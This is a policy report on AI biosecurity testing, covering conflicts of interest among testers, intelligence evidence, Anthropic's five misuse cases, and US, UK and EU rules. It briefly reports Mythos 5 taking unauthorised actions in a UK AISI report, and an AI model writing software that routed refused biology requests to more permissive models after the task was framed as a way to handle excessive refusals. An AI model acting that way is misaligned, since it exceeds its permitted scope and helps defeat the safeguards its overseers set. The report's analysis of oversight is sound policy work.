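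Joint biosecurity testing depends on both sides being able to disagree. A developer may have good reason to think that government testers have overstated a danger, perhaps because a novice could have found the same information in a textbook. If the developer fears for its government contracts, it may accept the finding without objecting and tell the testers less next time. In 2025 Anthropic gave government testers a record of its safeguards' known weaknesses. A company would be less likely to share such a record if it thought the same government might use it against the company.

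At a hearing in July, government lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Defense Department cannot evaluate them as it would hardware, Fortune reported. They were defending the blacklisting, but the same difficulty applies to biosecurity tests. When a test settles little, the conclusion depends more on the judgment of the officials who interpret it.

### Keeping access

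Like outside evaluators, UK AISI's staff may worry that they will lose access to a company's next model if they publish a harsh report. The institute has still published unwelcome results. Its report on unauthorised actions, most of them by Mythos 5, came out a few weeks before Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Even if the two events were unconnected, the institute's testers now know that a company can deny them access at short notice.

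In the United States, developers can still legally refuse CAISI access to a model after the June order, but they know that the Commerce Department can restrict the model's sale. This threat probably helps CAISI get access, but it may also make companies more guarded with CAISI's staff, who need informal help from developers' engineers to test safeguards properly.

Testers also have an institutional interest in finding danger. Britain set up its institute to study the most serious risks from AI, so several years of reassuring results would make its budget harder to defend. CAISI faces a similar temptation because it is asking for money from a Congress worried about AI. This incentive runs counter to the wish to please companies, but the two pressures may not cancel out.

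### Staff who move between companies and government

UK AISI's employees come from technology companies, universities and British intelligence agencies. CEPA's article reports that the institute hired leading people from Google DeepMind and other developers, and that this "helped build trust with companies". (The article's author held a policy fellowship funded by Google, though CEPA says it protects its writers' intellectual independence.) Such hires are useful because people who have built safeguards at a company know where they tend to fail, and developers will share more with testers who understand what they are looking at.

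The same trust could make testers too lenient. A former DeepMind researcher may still have friends there, or may share the company's view of which risks are serious. But people also leave companies because they disagree with them, and former employees can be the harshest critics. Intelligence staff bring loyalties too, and may be quicker to keep a finding secret. Adam Beaumont, the institute's interim director in May 2026, was previously a senior AI official at GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency.

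Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, had invested early in Anthropic and dealt with this financial conflict by selling his stake after he joined. The New York Times reported that the company's value had been about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon reach $900 billion. A stake worth £10,000 at the lower value would be worth about £2.25 million at the higher one, before allowing for dilution by new shares. Hogarth called the decision "expensive", and it is strong evidence that he took the conflict seriously.

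Selling shares doesn't remove the conflict of interest created by future jobs. Many of the obvious employers for a tester who leaves the institute are companies whose models it examines. A tester who expects to apply to one of them in two years has a reason not to embarrass it, though a reputation for finding serious flaws might impress the same company. Others who leave may start their own companies, as Bradley is now doing with an AI start-up in San Francisco. Many of the institute's staff gave up far higher pay, which counts against the idea that they care mainly about money.

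A government that refused to hire from AI companies would avoid some of these conflicts, but it would lose most of the people who can do the work. It would then rely even more on developers to explain their own models, so it would probably be less independent overall.

### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

On 24 October 2026 the British government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI against biological threats. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), it will be an independent nonprofit. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million between them.

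| Contributor | Contribution |
|---|---|
| British government | £100 million of public funding |
| OpenAI | £100 million in computing and model credits, plus access to its most capable relevant models |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million in model credits, access to models and technical support |
| Google DeepMind | Research collaborations, and possibly access to its models |
| Basecamp Research, a British company | Access to its AI models for biology, and expertise |

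The lab will begin by working on earlier detection of biological threats and faster development of vaccines and treatments. Its job is not to test OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. UK AISI, a separate body, already does that, so this conflict is much weaker than if the companies were paying for their own evaluations. The lab may also do a great deal of good, since better detection would help in an outbreak whether or not AI was involved.

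But some conflict remains, mainly for the government that set up the lab. The companies are contributing mostly their own products. Each company sets the price of its credits, so providing £100 million of them probably costs it less than that, and the lab can spend them only on that company's services. If the lab builds its systems for spotting outbreaks around Claude or GPT, replacing them could be slow and expensive, as the Pentagon found with Claude. Ministers who depended on both companies for a national biosecurity project might hesitate to publish a damaging test result or support a strict law.

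The lab's researchers will need models that answer difficult biology questions, so they may press for fewer refusals and wider access for scientists. They may well be right, since current filters often block legitimate work. But because their research will depend on access to the models, they will have a conflict of interest if the government also asks them how dangerous the models are.

The lab will work with Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, to inform the regulation of medicines designed with AI, a field in which Google DeepMind and other AI companies have commercial interests. Its scientific advisory committee will include members from industry, academia and non-profit organisations. The Cabinet Office had not named them when it announced the lab. The conflict of interest would be much greater if the contributing companies held half the seats than if only one member in ten came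 from industry.

Several things reduce the conflict. The public money gives the lab some freedom to buy what it needs elsewhere. The lab has two rival suppliers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the government has disclosed what each has promised. The lab also hopes for philanthropic funding, which could make it less dependent on both companies.

### The government's reply

Rishi Sunak, who created UK AISI as prime minister, told The New York Times that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework" and that the job belongs to democratic institutions. Voters can remove a government, legislators can question its officials, and judges can overrule it. Outsiders have fewer ways to hold a private company's managers to account. The Anthropic case partly supports this argument, because the company challenged the Defense Department in two courts and one of them ruled that the government had punished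 it illegally.

Government testers also do not lose sales when a launch is late, whereas a developer's own team may face pressure to finish by a certain date. UK AISI, for example, kept testing OpenAI's biological safeguards through two product launches. Government testers are not entirely free of the developer's schedule, because the developer usually decides when they first see a model, but their bonuses should not depend on whether the company ships it on time.

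Being a customer can improve a government's judgment, because officials who plan to use a model in a hospital or a biodefence laboratory want to know its faults beforehand. Different parts of a government may also have competing interests, which makes it harder for any one of them to suppress a result. In June 2026, for instance, the White House restricted a model that the NSA was using, so the NSA's wishes as a customer evidently did not decide the matter.

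These are good reasons to involve governments. Another is that governments have secret knowledge of threats, which even a private evaluator with no conflict of interest would lack. But accountability works only when someone outside the executive can see the results. Members of Congress could ask in August why CAISI's reports had stopped, but without the reports they could not judge whether officials had understated or exaggerated a danger.

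## What do intelligence reports say about AI and biological weapons, and how good is the evidence?

Governments contribute mainly secret knowledge of threats to joint testing, but they have published very little of what they know about AI and biology. The most detailed public evidence comes from a company, Anthropic, which in September 2026 described five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic did not claim that any of the scientists meant harm.

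Intelligence findings on AI and biological weapons come in several kinds, which rest on different evidence. An intelligence agency's assessment is a judgment about people who are trying to hide something, such as those running a state's secret weapons programme. Analysts piece it together from intercepted messages, satellite images and informants, and they can rarely repeat an observation.

In a classified model test, testers with security clearance give a model tasks based on what they know of real weapons programmes. This is closer to an experiment than an intelligence report is, because another team with the same clearance could repeat it. The result shows what the model can do, but not whether anyone hostile has tried to use it. CAISI's agreements with developers allow such tests, but no government appears to have published a result on biology.

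A threat intelligence report is a company's published account of how it found people misusing its products. The company can read what a suspect typed, which few intelligence officers can, but it may know almost nothing else about the person.

An official who mentions "intelligence" that AI is raising the biological threat could mean any of these. For example, a classified test might find that a model could help a trained team, and an agency might believe that a hostile state has such a team. Both could be right even if the team has never used the model.

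### Likelihood and confidence

US intelligence agencies state how likely something is separately from how good their evidence is. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets their analytic standards, "likely" and "probably" both mean a probability of 55 to 80 per cent, and "almost certainly" means 95 to 99 per cent. Analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the quality of their sources, whether those sources agree, and how much the judgment relies on assumptions.

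Someone who has tossed a coin 10,000 times and seen about 5,000 heads can put the chance of heads at 50 per cent with high confidence. Someone who has never seen the coin and suspects it is bent might also say 50 per cent, but with low confidence. Ten more tosses would hardly change the first person's estimate, but could change the second person's a great deal.

In January 2025, the CIA judged with low confidence that COVID-19 was more likely to have come from research than from nature. A reader who saw only a headline might have thought the agency had discovered where the virus came from, but its judgment rested on thin evidence. Other American agencies considered a natural origin more likely.

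The directive tells analysts not to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers easily confuse them. For example, an agency might judge that a terrorist group is probably not using AI to develop a biological weapon, but have low confidence in that judgment because it has no informant in the group. A minister who heard only the likelihood might relax too soon.

### The 2026 Annual Threat Assessment

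US intelligence agencies report to Congress every year on the main threats to the country. The 2026 Annual Threat Assessment, published in March, discusses AI and biological weapons in separate sections, neither of which connects the two (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026). The AI section covers competition with China, the use of AI in recent wars and its potential to help design weapons, but does not mention biology.

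The section on weapons of mass destruction does not mention AI. The agencies wrote that China, North Korea and Russia "probably maintain" the ability to make and use traditional biological agents. They also warned that advances in biotechnology "could lead to novel biological threats". Their examples included gene editing and bioinformatics (the computer analysis of biological data). Bioinformatics was the closest they came to mentioning AI. They gave no confidence levels for these judgments, so the public can't tell how good the evidence behind them is.

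Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, also discussed AI and biological weapons separately when she presented the assessment to the Senate. In her prepared statement (ODNI, 2026), she warned that AI could help with weapons design and, in a later passage, that biological warfare capabilities were growing.

She was more specific about computer crime, describing an August 2025 operation in which criminals used an AI tool to extort governments, health services and religious institutions. Her description closely matches a case Anthropic published that month. If it is the same case, the agencies' one concrete example of criminals misusing AI came from an AI developer.

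The agencies may have said nothing about AI and biology because they had no evidence good enough to include, or because they kept the evidence for classified briefings, which they offer in the assessment's foreword. They may also have left the subject out because they were writing mainly about the coming year and used information only up to 14 March, about two months before Anthropic investigated the first of its five cases.

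Politics or editorial choice may also help explain why the report doesn't link AI to biological weapons. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the agencies gave AI more space than in 2024 but left out disinformation. They had been willing to link AI to weapons before, since the 2024 edition raised the possibility that AI could help create new chemical weapons. The omission is therefore weak evidence that the agencies see no danger.

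Britain's domestic intelligence agency, MI5, has been more direct. It warned in 2026 that AI could change the threat from biological weapons, EconoTimes reported. But the public can't tell from "could" how likely MI5 thinks this is.

The American agencies wrote that the most likely terrorist attacker inside the United States is someone acting alone. One of their examples is a 16-year-old who rammed a police car with a stolen vehicle and tried to stab an officer. Such a person is much more like the novices in the Active Site trial than a state's weapons scientists. According to GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, recent UN and EU work also stresses that non-state groups would need specialist expertise, controlled materials and a suitable laboratory. GNET itself worries that chatbots may lower these barriers.

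### Anthropic's five cases and Google's one

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven kinds of misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including computer crime, fraud and biological misuse. Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence that people might be misusing its products to develop biological weapons. None of the five biological cases involved Mythos or Fable, Anthropic's most capable models.

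| Subject of the research | What worried Anthropic | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| A mosquito-borne virus | The work was planned for a military institute, and the researchers used a platform that hid where they were | Anthropic's filter blocked the requests for help with a grant application, but Claude later helped edit research documents |
| Bird flu | The work could have produced a virus with pandemic potential, and the researcher hid their location and identity | Weaker Claude models helped plan studies, analyse data and write up the work |
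| A virus family that includes smallpox | The laboratory had links to a state, and the account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen customers | Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
| Venoms | The work belonged to a state-supported programme and could have led to harmful compounds as well as medicines | Claude helped with computer-based research |
| Toxins | The work belonged to a national programme, and the researcher asked Claude to keep descriptions vague | Claude helped with computer-based research and progress reports |

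The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only with weaker models, because Anthropic's filters blocked this kind of work on the stronger ones. Anthropic estimated that Claude gave limited, mostly clerical help. Opus 5 gave the grant applicant far more, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plans.

Claude probably saved the applicant a lot of work, since an hour is very little time for a grant application. But it helped with writing, not with an experiment, and a trained virologist could presumably have written the application without it. Anthropic had no comparison group in any of the five cases, so its estimates of uplift are only investigators' impressions from reading conversations.

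Anthropic's filter let most of the venom and toxin work through, as intended, because the company built it to stop novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The researchers doing this work were experts studying new compounds that might become medicines or poisons. Anthropic concluded that a filter alone can't separate good uses from bad ones in such work, and that developers should offer their most capable biological models only to users they have vetted.

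The company banned the accounts it found and used what it had learned to improve its safeguards. In the case of the mosquito-borne virus, it also told government authorities and other AI developers, and worked with partners to shut down the networks that had hidden the users' locations. The platform's operator returned within days. When a biology request was one Claude would refuse, the platform sent it to other companies' more permissive models. Claude had written much of the software that did this, after the developer described the task as a way to deal with excessive refusals.

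Google Threat Intelligence Group published its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) in the same month. It includes one biological case, in which a user tried to create a guide to developing a biological weapon, according to *Trump-Xi Summit*, an article for the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative by its director of biological policy, Nathan Paxton.

The user Google describes seems to have made their purpose much clearer than the scientists Anthropic describes. That is better evidence of intent, but it may also suggest a less serious threat. Anthropic notes that people who openly state a harmful purpose are often unsophisticated, because a capable weapons scientist would know to hide it.

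In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) suggests judging disclosures like these by what the model could and could not help each person do. He says people tend to conclude instead that AI has made biological weapons frighteningly easy to get, or that the safeguards worked and there is nothing to worry about. By his standard, Anthropic's cases show that AI can save experts time on planning, analysis and writing. They do not show that it helped anyone make a weapon, and Anthropic wrote that they are not evidence of an imminent threat. Panjabi also proposes agreeing in advance on which events should trigger action.

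### How Anthropic judged intent

Anthropic considered whether the research involved a virus that could cause a pandemic, where the work would take place, who was funding it, and whether the users had hidden their identity or location. Paxton describes this as combining technical characteristics with social context. He also warns that using a biological tool reveals "almost nothing" about what the user intends.

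Each sign has an innocent explanation. Military institutes study infectious diseases partly to protect soldiers, and many governments pay for research on viruses and toxins. Concealment looks more suspicious, but any scientist in the countries concerned has to hide their location to use Claude, even for vaccine research, because Anthropic does not offer it there.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 researchers in these countries use Claude and 100 of them work for weapons programmes. All 10,000 have to hide their location, so knowing that a researcher does so leaves the chance that they work on weapons at 1 per cent.

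Now suppose that half of the weapons researchers ask Claude to keep its descriptions vague, and that 5 per cent of the others do the same, perhaps to protect unpublished results from rivals. Then 50 weapons researchers and 495 ordinary ones would ask for vagueness, so someone who asks would have about a 9 per cent chance of working on weapons. This would be a good reason to investigate, but most of the people investigated would be innocent.

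Several signs together can make a stronger case if they are independent. State funding, a state laboratory and a link to the military often go together, so an investigator who counts them as three separate warnings will overestimate the danger.

Anthropic called the users "working scientists" and withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because identifying them could put them at risk. It banned the venom and toxin researchers for using Claude from countries where the company does not offer it, so it did not have to decide whether they were building weapons. These bans are evidence that the users broke Anthropic's access rules, but they provide little evidence about whether the research itself was dangerous.

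But Anthropic gave no confidence levels for its biological findings, although elsewhere in the same report it attributed attempts to copy its models to specific Chinese companies "with high confidence". Anthropic inferred from the existence of later research documents that the work on the mosquito-borne virus had gone beyond a funding proposal. Those documents described the changes to the virus mainly as a loss of biological function. The research may have been safer than Anthropic had feared, or the researchers may have chosen reassuring words, and readers cannot tell which from the published account.

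A false accusation could harm more than the accused scientist. Paxton draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that leaders act more on their reading of ambiguous signals than on objective facts. Rival states usually assume the worst of each other, and Paxton worries that competition over AI could lead China to suspect the United States of wanting biological weapons. American officials could make the same mistake about China if they read too much into a scientist's chats.

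### What outsiders can check, and what the company cannot see

Outsiders can check very little of Anthropic's account. Without the laboratories' names, an independent virologist can't look up their published work or ask their directors what the projects were for.

Anthropic showed the report to at least one outside expert before releasing it. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who oversaw biological defence programmes, called the findings "chilling", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. His opinion carries weight because he has worked on such threats for decades. But a reviewer would need to see the conversations, as well as Anthropic's account of them, to judge whether the company had understood its users correctly.

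Anthropic also has an interest in how people read the cases, which support its policy of keeping Claude out of certain countries and its plan to offer powerful biological models only to vetted users. But some details embarrass the company, such as the banned operator's quick return.

Anthropic also presented the five cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often scientists misused Claude. The closest thing to a count comes from a search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, which found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. Some had notable potential for harm, but Anthropic did not say how many.

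Nobody knows what share of serious misuse Anthropic's investigators catch, because measuring it would require knowing about the cases they missed. Five detected cases would imply about ten in total if they catch half, but about 250 if they catch one in 50.

What Anthropic found also depends on where it looked. All five cases involved users who had got around its location restrictions, and its 30-day search covered only institutions in adversarial states. Anthropic would be less likely to notice a weapons researcher with an ordinary account in a country where it does business. The cases are therefore good evidence that scientists in restricted countries want to use Claude, but they cannot show that these scientists are more likely than others to misuse it.

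A company sees only its own users' activity, and sometimes only part of it. Anthropic has agreed not to keep some business customers' conversations, so its investigators can't review them later. When the platform sent requests to a competitor's model, the competitor may have received the most worrying ones. If someone runs an open model on their own computer, no company has a record of how they use it.

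Companies also decide which cases to publish. The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people asked ChatGPT how to build biological weapons or make poisons in the year from summer 2025, and that some received step-by-step guides, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. OpenAI employees reportedly said that high school biology students could have followed the guides. OpenAI suspended the accounts, but the public learned the numbers from a newspaper. Many of those people may have been curious or testing the model, so the figure is better evidence of how often people ask than of how many are dangerous.

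### Iraq and the Soviet Union

Intelligence agencies have made serious mistakes by both overestimating and underestimating biological weapons programs. In an October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of assessment, US agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons and reported that it had mobile plants for making more. Investigators found neither the weapons nor the plants after the 2003 invasion.

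A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Virtually all the information on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants came from one Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. German intelligence officers questioned him and passed his claims to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports based on them. The CIA could not question him directly until 2004. Because there were so many reports, an analyst could easily have missed that they all relied on one source.

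A few other sources seemed to support him. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002 but had not withdrawn that source's original report, so analysts still used it in the estimate five months later.

The agencies also stated with high confidence that they were failing to detect parts of Iraq's weapons programmes. They had some reason to think so, because Iraq had hidden an offensive biological programme from UN inspectors until 1995. But once analysts assumed that Iraq was hiding its weapons, finding none no longer counted against their theory. In May 2003 the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency identified two captured trailers as mobile biological plants. The Iraq Survey Group, which led the search for weapons, later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly built to make hydrogen.

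Western governments made the opposite mistake with the Soviet Union. The Soviet government joined the treaty banning biological weapons in the 1970s while secretly expanding its own programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. American officials suspected that the Soviets were breaking the treaty, especially after anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979. But they did not grasp the size of the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, the organisation's first deputy director, defected to the United States in 1992 and told American officials much more.

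The Soviet government had blamed the Sverdlovsk deaths on contaminated meat, and some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found that plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team that went to the city, interviewed survivors and families, and mapped where the victims had been. Most had been in a narrow zone downwind of a military laboratory. The team published its findings in 1994, so other scientists could examine the evidence, but only 15 years after the outbreak.

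In 1981, the American government still knew little about Biopreparat, a secret Soviet biological weapons program, but it accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxin weapons to its allies in Southeast Asia. The accusation never gained solid support, and scientists later found that samples of the supposed weapon, known as "yellow rain", consisted largely of pollen from bee droppings.

Past warnings about biological weapons were wrong about Iraq's mobile plants but right about Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons program. Believing every warning would have been a mistake, and dismissing them all would have been a serious one. It would have helped more to ask how many independent sources supported each claim and what evidence could have shown it to be false.

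Anthropic's cases raise the same questions. The company cites Biopreparat to explain why harmless-looking research can still deserve suspicion. Most of Biopreparat's thousands of scientists believed they were doing basic or defensive research, so their chats with an AI model would probably have looked innocent too. This is a fair point, but it can lead to the mistake analysts made about Iraq, because if a secret weapons programme would also produce innocent-looking conversations, no conversation can clear a scientist.

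The five cases also all come from a single source, Anthropic, even when officials, experts and newspapers repeat them. If the authorities that received Anthropic's findings know which institute was involved, they may be able to check the company's account against satellite images, purchasing records and reports from their own informants. No government appears to have published such a comparison.

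## How have intelligence findings been turned into rules?

In 2026 the American government acted on findings about AI mainly through private talks with developers, one executive order and a voluntary accord. The order concerns hacking rather than biology, and the White House has kept its implementation framework secret. The European Union and California instead passed laws that require developers to assess the risk that their models could help someone build biological weapons and to report what they find.

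### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 in response to a finding about computer security. In April, Anthropic had announced that its Mythos model was very good at hacking. It at first gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could look for weaknesses in their software. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, traces the order to that announcement in his article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

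An earlier draft of Trump's AI order would have given agencies 90 days to test new models. CyberScoop reported that Trump postponed signing it in May, hours before the planned announcement. The version he signed allows up to 30 days. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent denied that the administration had scaled the order back, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026).

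*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities" and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA helps set that standard and also decides which models meet it.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. The framework lets a developer ask the government whether a model still in development would be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model early to "trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. Officials may therefore see a model well before the public does, although news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release.

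The order sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum, so a developer that handed over its model for three days would still meet its terms. Even the full 30 days would be too short for an eight-week laboratory trial like Active Site's.

The order also states that it does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" and that it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court.

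### What the order leaves out about biology

The order does not mention biology. It gives the Department of Health and Human Services no named role and lists NIST, which runs CAISI, only as an agency to consult. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for members of Congress, describes a designation that depends on a model's cyber capabilities. The order also creates a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies can coordinate repairs to software flaws, but sets up nothing similar for biological findings.

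The government probably tests some of the same models for biological risk anyway. CAISI's agreements with developers do not depend on the order, and biosecurity is one of CAISI's duties. Agencies with access to a covered model could also test it for biological risk, unless the terms of access forbid it. But the public doesn't know whether they do, what result would worry them, or whether they would ask a developer to delay a model because of such a result.

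The framework might contain the answers to these questions. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day the White House discussed it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the administration had no plans to publish the framework. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner listed which models it covers as one of the open questions. There is no sign that the White House has released it since.

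### How voluntary the review is

The government restricted two companies' models before the framework was finished. On 12 June it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. The shutdown lasted 19 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. The order was meant to protect national security, but it also stopped UK AISI, one of the world's leading testers, from examining the model.

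Two weeks later, OpenAI showed the government its plans for GPT-5.6 and what the model could do. At officials' request, it released the model on 26 June only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. The public got access on 9 July, after the administration approved a wider launch. A private briefing had led to a restricted release without any published rule, and the evidence behind the officials' request does not appear to be public.

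The Center for American Progress calls this licensing that is "voluntary" in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank closer to the political right, reaches much the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026). Both are probably right that the export controls made it harder for OpenAI to refuse. But OpenAI may also have agreed that a gradual release was sensible, and the delay was only 13 days. The Center for American Progress also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

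Just Security, a journal of law and policy, argued that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system that Congress had not authorized. A request avoids that problem as long as the company agrees.

### Senator Warner's account of Mythos

On 11 June, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". He said the information came from General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command. Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, was arguing for mandatory tests before models are released.

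None of the scheduled witnesses had the inside knowledge to confirm or correct this. The Senate Banking Committee's hearing page, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), lists people from an industry association and three research organisations.

The Economist quoted Warner accurately, but social media users turned the quotation into a claim that the NSA had confirmed a breach. There had been no outside attack, and the agency had reportedly used Mythos to probe its own networks, as Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, said it would be a mistake to read the quotation literally and that he should have added caveats. He thought the result must have depended on other tools and very particular conditions.

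Later in June an unnamed official gave the Associated Press a more limited account, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together and that it had found some weaknesses within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

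Finding a weakness in a system is different from breaking into it, and the public cannot tell which one Rudd described to Warner. Judging the result would also require knowing how many systems the testers examined, what access they gave the model at the start, and how it compared with a skilled team using older tools, which might also have found weaknesses within hours. The account is good evidence that a senior official was alarmed, but without these details it does little to show how much Mythos had added to the danger.

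Outsiders could test part of the claim. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders asked the government to lift its restrictions on Anthropic's models, writing that the models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Many of these people regularly used other models for the same work. If a senator repeated a secret finding about biology, far fewer people could test it, because the relevant experiment would be unsafe or illegal for most people to run.

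### The reported halt to CAISI's publications

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June, based on unnamed sources, that officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out the executive order. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of those officials. The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or the development of biological weapons. CAISI would continue testing for the government.

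Many later accounts omit that this was a pause tied to the order, and several add no evidence of their own. In a letter of 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, referred only to "reports" of the instruction (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In August, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, also cited public reporting when he asked the Commerce Department to justify the instruction and reply by 1 September (Khanna, 2026). A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the report, telling the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

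CAISI has published model assessments since then, but they seem to cover only Chinese models. NIST released an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 17 July and later published a joint test with UK AISI of Kimi K3. The last assessment of an American model on NIST's list appears to be the joint test of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. The pause may have stopped reports that were about to appear, or it may have formalized a gap in reports on American models that had already lasted 18 months.

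In its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, CAISI found that the model's safeguards block fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it used for comparison. CAISI added that anyone who runs an open model on their own computers can get around its safeguards anyway.

There is a reasonable case for treating the two countries' models differently. People can already download GLM-5.2, so publishing its weaknesses warns users and gives attackers little they could not find themselves. If testers delay reporting a weakness in an American model, its developer can fix it before the report comes out. But the need for time to fix weaknesses would justify delaying reports by weeks or months, not withholding them permanently, and Americans are much more likely to use the models that CAISI no longer reports on.

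Budd argued for publication because open findings help American researchers and companies, and wrote that CAISI's work on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, helped businesses avoid unsafe models. He also supported the NSA's role and asked for publication only "to the extent possible". Khanna complained that CAISI was refusing to publish findings on how Chinese models manipulate content, so the limits on publication may also affect some work on foreign models.

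In May, the Commerce Department also removed, without explanation, the part of its website describing CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Microsoft, which has agreed to let CAISI test its models, did not sign.

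The companies accepted a four-point plan focused on "robust internal controls" and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. At the same event, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

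The promise of independent audits could still be useful, because Stelling and colleagues found few developers promising any outside checking in 2025. Its value depends largely on who chooses the auditors, what they can see and whether they can publish their findings. A company that broke a "morally binding" promise would not be fined, and it would face embarrassment only if the breach became known.

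### Anthropic's appeal to the UN Security Council

Six days before the accord, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the UN Security Council to seek limited agreements first, and suggested banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons. He spoke by video at a meeting convened by France, the Council's first to focus specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI (Stanciuc (2026), in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*). Anthropic had published its report on misuse, which included the five biological cases, 13 days earlier.

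International law already bans most of what Amodei described. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop or produce biological weapons by any method, including AI. Security Council Resolution 1540, from 2004, requires every country to prohibit by law terrorists and other non-state groups from making them. A new ban would add little unless it also required governments to regulate AI developers, for example by making them test their models or report attempted misuse.

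The convention has no inspectors to check compliance, and talks to create an inspection system collapsed in 2001. A ban on using AI for biological weapons would be at least as hard to enforce, because a state could run an open model on its own computers. Russia and China can also veto Security Council resolutions, and US intelligence agencies believe both probably still have the ability to make biological weapons. They might support a ban that nobody could check, but would have more reason to resist one with inspections.

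Starting with biological weapons makes sense, since almost every government already opposes them in public. Amodei's proposal would also suit Anthropic, which already tests its models for dangerous biological abilities and would have to change less than a competitor that doesn't.

### What the EU and California require

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both cover biological risk and create legal duties. They apply to the largest models whether or not an intelligence agency has found a threat.

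Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how a company can comply. It names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. Companies can choose not to sign, as Meta did, but the law still applies to them.

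SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The definition specifically includes expert-level help with a biological weapon. Large developers must publish a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessment of these risks and the role outside evaluators played in it.

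| | What developers do | What the public can see | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
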